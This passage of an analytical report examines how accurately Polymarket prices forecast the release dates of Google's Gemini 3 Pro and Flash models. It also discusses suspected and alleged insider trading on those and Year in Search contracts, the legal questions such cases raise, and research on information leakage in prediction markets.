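Only the forecast in the top row was made weeks ahead, and it isn't from Polymarket. The others were made when the app already contained advertising copy and the press was calling the launch imminent. Their good scores reflect skill at reading late news and are not evidence that Polymarket's traders could have picked the right week as early as October. No October prices are known for the deadlines that Google met.

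The inferred price for the 18th is the most impressive of them because it pointed to a single day rather than a week. The exact-day prices score 0.012 when averaged over the 13 outcomes still possible that morning, compared with 0.071 for giving each outcome the same chance.

A proper comparison with Manifold would need its prices for 18 November from the same days as Polymarket's. The known Manifold prices are from about 3 November and cover only the days up to the 10th. Bayesian's advice from that time can serve as a baseline instead. It amounted to spreading the probability evenly over 18 midweek days, and nine of those fell before the 22 November deadline, which gives the 50% in the table.

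By 16 November, six of the 18 days had passed without a release. Three of the remaining 12 were in the coming week, so a forecaster who had ignored all the news since 3 November would have put the chance of a release by the 22nd at 25%, while Polymarket's price was 69%. Moving from 25% to 69% requires a likelihood ratio of 6.7, about twice the 3.3 required for the reported rise from 69% to 88%. If Polymarket's traders started from something like Bayesian's even spread, they changed their estimate more in response to what they learned in the first half of November than to anything that followed Pichai's reply.

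The Metaculus estimate of 22 November falls between the two. If it was the median, as the site's headline estimates usually are, Metaculus forecasters saw roughly even odds of a release by that date. Polymarket's traders were more confident and right, but one release is not enough evidence that they were better forecasters.

Bayesian had also advised Manifold's users to "assume you are lacking market info and trade less" when any one day's probability rose above 20%. This was sound advice for Polymarket too, where an account originally called AlphaRaccoon reportedly made over $150,000 on the timing of the launch, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*.

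## Gemini 3 Flash and the suspicion of insider trading

Ten days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, traders were already fairly sure when Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper version, would follow. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) gives the prices of the deadline contracts on 28 November. The differences between successive prices imply an 82% chance of a release between 16 and 31 December.

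| Deadline | Price of Yes on 28 November | Chance since the previous deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 1 cent | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| 15 December | 9 cents | 8% | No | 0.0081 |
| 31 December | 91 cents | 82% | Yes | 0.0081 |

In Struct's archive, the last trades in the contract with a 15 December deadline priced No at 99.9 cents, and those in the contract with a 17 December deadline priced Yes at 99.9 cents. The release therefore came on 16 or 17 December, within the window traders favoured.

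The three prices have an average score of 0.005. A forecaster who was certain of a release in 2025 but had no idea of the day, and so spread the probability evenly over the remaining 33 days, would have scored 0.090. The Flash prices also date from more than two weeks before the release, whereas nearly all the known Polymarket prices for Gemini 3 Pro come from the last days before its release. But if Google had released Flash on 15 December, a day or two earlier, the average would have been 0.279.

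The Flash contracts also carried a naming risk. The rule for Gemini 3.0 had accepted a successor to Gemini 2.0 under another name, but the Flash rule required a product "explicitly named Gemini 3.0 Flash". Google left out the ".0" again, so the rule, read literally, excluded the model traders were betting on. Someone who knew Google's launch date would still have faced that risk.

### Three accounts and one window

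ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, was less interested in the prices than in who was betting. It named three accounts, identified by a monitoring service called PolyBeats, that had all bet on the second half of December:

- gladitya had put $14,000 into No for 30 November, No for 15 December and Yes for 31 December. Its only earlier trade was a winning bet on another Gemini release, which made nearly $10,000.
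- NCW had put $17,810 into No for 15 December and Yes for 31 December, and had never traded anything else.
- ambuscade held more than $50,000 in the Flash contracts, although its previous five positions averaged less than $50.

ChainCatcher treated the agreement between the accounts as a sign of inside information, meaning confidential knowledge a trader has through work or a personal connection. The agreement is weak evidence of this because the three deadlines allowed only four answers: by the end of November, early December, late December or not in 2025. Anyone who expected Flash in 2025 but not in the next two weeks would have bought the same shares as these accounts.

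By 28 November, gladitya's account was up more than 40%. Most of its shares were probably worth about 91 cents by then, so it had paid roughly 65 cents on average. At that price, buying No for 15 December together with Yes for 31 December breaks even if the chance of a release between the two dates is 30%. So gladitya apparently bet on late December when prices implied a much lower chance of a release then, and its shares later rose. These trades are consistent with inside information, but also with a good guess.

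Public information explains part of the bet. Google often released models in December, and with Pro out, it was reasonable to expect a Flash model by the end of the year. Public information explains less well why traders thought the second half of December ten times as likely as the first. Sightings in Google's apps had preceded the Pro launch by about a week, so a trader who saw nothing similar for Flash could rule out a release at the end of November, but had little reason to rule out one on 10 December. No known public clue from before 28 November pointed to the second half of December. The suspicion has some basis, but the evidence for it is limited to three accounts and one news item.

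The number of similar accounts that lost is unknown. PolyBeats selected accounts that had made matching bets, and ChainCatcher does not count the newcomers who bet thousands of dollars on an early December release. Struct lists 1,171 traders in the 15 December contract without separating winners from losers. Some new accounts certainly lost too. One, whose name ends in a computer timestamp for 27 November, paid $9.25 for 2,500 Yes shares shortly before they became worthless. That sum is trivial, and a few losing bets the size of ambuscade's would be much more informative.

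ChainCatcher published before the outcome was known, so it could not have chosen the bets because they won. But all three bets depended on the same release date, so their wins count as one correct prediction. An insider would almost always have been right, and the market price on 28 November implied an 82% chance of winning for anyone who made that bet. The outcome therefore raises the odds of the insider theory by a factor of only about 1.2. With the 30% chance implied by gladitya's purchase price, the factor is 3.3, which is still modest.

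Similar suspicions arose about OpenAI. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. That is an average of about $3,300 each, which is little money for risking a job at an AI company. The traders may not have been employees, or they may have been employees who did not expect to be caught.

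### AlphaRaccoon's Gemini bet

The Polymarket account AlphaRaccoon reportedly made over $150,000 by picking the launch day of Gemini 3 Pro. Miguel writes in *A Google Insider?* that the account placed this bet "before any public hints existed". According to Gizmodo, it later made $1.15 million in under 24 hours by betting on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of the people and topics that users looked up most.

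That last claim can't be right as it stands. The exact-day contracts probably opened only in mid-November, after the autumn's leaks and Pichai's promise of a 2025 release, so a bet on the exact day could hardly have come before them. Miguel may have meant that nothing public yet pointed to 18 November in particular. That could be true, but showing it would require a dated trade.

Neither article gives the dates or prices of the account's Gemini trades, so the size of the profit is hard to interpret. At 20 cents a share, a trader needed only $37,500 to make $150,000 on the 18 November contract, but would have been betting boldly against the market. At 64.6 cents, the probable price shortly before the launch, the stake would have been about $274,000. A trader could have made that bet based on the leaked model card, which was public for hours before Google's announcement. Gizmodo notes that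 the Gemini bet was "not nearly as asymmetric" as some of the later ones, which fits a higher purchase price.

Both articles also place the Gemini win "months" before the Year in Search payout, but the two were 16 days apart. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, and Miguel gives the account's handle, so readers could look up when it traded. Until someone publishes the dated trades, the Gemini profit is little more than a reason to look more closely at AlphaRaccoon.

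### The charges against Michele Spagnuolo

On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the office named Spagnuolo as the person it believes was behind the account. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, filed a civil case the same day. All claims in the complaints are allegations.

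According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, Spagnuolo allegedly opened the confidential Year in Search data on about 15 October 2025 and began betting the next day. On 27 November he allegedly looked again, learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, and about three hours later bet on d4vd, whose odds were close to zero. Google published the list on 4 December.

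*Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the largest stakes from the criminal complaint. The last column below is calculated from the stakes and prices.

| Bet | Stake | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori not first | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV not first | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump not first | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
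| Donald Trump not in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

These four bets account for about $790,000 of the alleged $1.2 million profit. Each outcome was priced above 50%, although the complaint describes the account's roughly 25 bets as being on outcomes "that the market treated as unlikely". If the prices were fair and the outcomes independent, someone with no inside information would have had a 28% chance of winning all four. The near-perfect record across all the bets, the d4vd wager and the alleged records of data access together make a much stronger case, but nothing comparable is public about Gemini.

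The prosecutors' press release does not mention Gemini. The law firm Sidley's summary of both complaints, *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), describes only Year in Search trades, and the $1.2 million comes entirely from them. This does not rule out insider trading in the Gemini bet. To charge Spagnuolo over it, prosecutors would need evidence that he knew the launch date before he traded, and they may not have it.

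One alleged transfer suggests that the account held other money. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) reports that about 5.045 million units of a dollar-pegged currency allegedly left the account after the Year in Search contracts settled. The alleged stakes and profit on those contracts add up to less than $4 million. The remaining million or so could include Gemini winnings, but it could equally be a deposit or the proceeds of unrelated bets.

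Google placed Spagnuolo on leave. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson describing the tool involved as "available to all employees", while the FBI spoke of "elevated access". If Google is right, a great many people could have made the same bets. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers told the judge they were considering several defences. No ruling on the charges is known.

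### Would the same law cover a launch date?

The commodities charge requires the contracts to be "swaps", a type of derivative. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* explains that the definition includes payments that depend on an event with a commercial consequence. To show such a consequence for the Year in Search contracts, the CFTC relies on the list's effect on Google's profits. Sidley thinks this is harder to argue than in the earlier case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Its reason is that Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices.

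Prosecutors in Van Dyke's case call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Van Dyke is due to stand trial in New York, and whether the contracts are swaps is still an open question (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

Although a new Gemini model plainly has commercial consequences, the exact day of its release mostly doesn't, and Alphabet's investors had barely reacted to talk of an imminent launch. A court might therefore more readily call a year-end deadline contract a swap than an exact-day one. That would be odd, because an insider's knowledge is worth most in the exact-day contract.

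Prosecutors can charge wire fraud even when no swap is involved, but they must show that the trader took property. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on knowledge of what its homepage would feature. According to Sidley, the court required proof that the information had commercial value to OpenSea. The Spagnuolo complaint accordingly describes how a surprise announcement brings Google attention and advertising. Prosecutors could make a similar argument about the Gemini launch, though Google had hinted at it for weeks.

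Spagnuolo's residence in Switzerland is a further problem for the government. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, point out that commodities law applies abroad only where there is a "direct and significant" connection to US commerce. The trades took place on Polymarket's international platform, which bars Americans, and the government has not alleged that anyone who took the other side of them was in the United States. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin consider the harm to Google, a US company, the government's best argument. The same argument would apply to a leaked Gemini date if Google could show that the leak harmed it.

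### Hidden facts or other people's money

Some of Polymarket's users were pleased with AlphaRaccoon. One of them, Juraj Bednar, wrote "You want insider trading!" in a post that Gizmodo quotes. On this view, people watch a prediction market to learn what will happen, and someone who knows the answer makes the price more accurate by betting on it, with the profit as payment for the information. Polymarket seemed relaxed in December, when one of its accounts advertised the win and asked "Who is AlphaRaccoon?", but by May it was taking credit for helping prosecutors.

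The objection to insider trading is that insiders profit at other traders' expense from information that belongs to their employer. Struct lists no fees on the Flash contracts, so every dollar one trader won was a dollar another lost. Traders who expect to face insiders will also demand better prices or stay away, and the market's prices become less informative when those traders leave.

The Year in Search case, if the allegations are true, gives little support to the first view. Gizmodo puts the gain on d4vd at nearly 20 times the stake, which implies an average price of about 5 cents. The price must therefore have stayed low for most of the account's buying, and insiders benefit from keeping it low. Until 27 November, the inside information allegedly favoured Kendrick Lamar, so anyone who had copied a bet based on it would have backed the wrong person. A leaked launch date can also turn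 out to be wrong, because Google can change its plans.

Insiders sometimes inform other traders by accident. Michigan Public (2026) describes Discord users who search for large, unusual trades and urge others to copy them. One advised a fellow trader to "Check AlphaRaccoon account". Copying spreads an insider's information faster than one account could, but it also spreads mistakes, since a rich and overconfident outsider can trade in the same pattern.

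*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts with $13.76 billion in trading volume. They tested whether accounts did better than chance, and found that 3.14% of them were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. That is about 54,000 accounts, of which at most 1,950 were candidates for trading on non-public information. So even if every candidate was an insider, more than 96% of the informed accounts were not, and presumably belonged to people who read the news well. However, these figures count accounts rather than the money they traded, and a single insider can dominate a small contract.

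Insider trading costs other traders a considerable amount. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of $143 million in anomalous profits on Polymarket over two years. The figure comes from a statistical screen that can flag unusually good forecasters as well as insiders, so it is better read as a rough measure of suspicious profits than as the total made from insider trading.

Launch contracts are an obvious place to look for insider trading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved deadline contracts. This makes sense, because somebody inside an organisation often chooses the date. But the documented cases are few, and the percentage means little without a figure for how common deadline contracts are overall.

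Some of the known cases resemble that of the Flash accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six newly created accounts that bought Yes shares, some for as little as 10 cents, hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, and made about $1.2 million. The Flash bettors had less to gain and acted weeks ahead rather than hours.

Deadline contracts are also hard to screen for leaks. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to measure how far prices had moved before the news came out, and found that one way of dating the news failed because prices had already collapsed as traders gave up on the event. A similar problem would affect any test of gladitya's trades, because a No share for 15 December gains value with each day that passes without a release. Part of the account's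 40% profit may have come simply from waiting.

Keeping insiders out would probably do little harm to Polymarket's forecasts, because few of the informed accounts are suspected of insider trading. The industry has started to try. Sidley reports that in June 2026 a leading prediction market announced it would require certain users to verify their employer before trading in contracts with a high risk of insider trading. A check like that might stop a Google engineer from betting on Gemini, but it wouldn't stop the engineer's friend from doing so.
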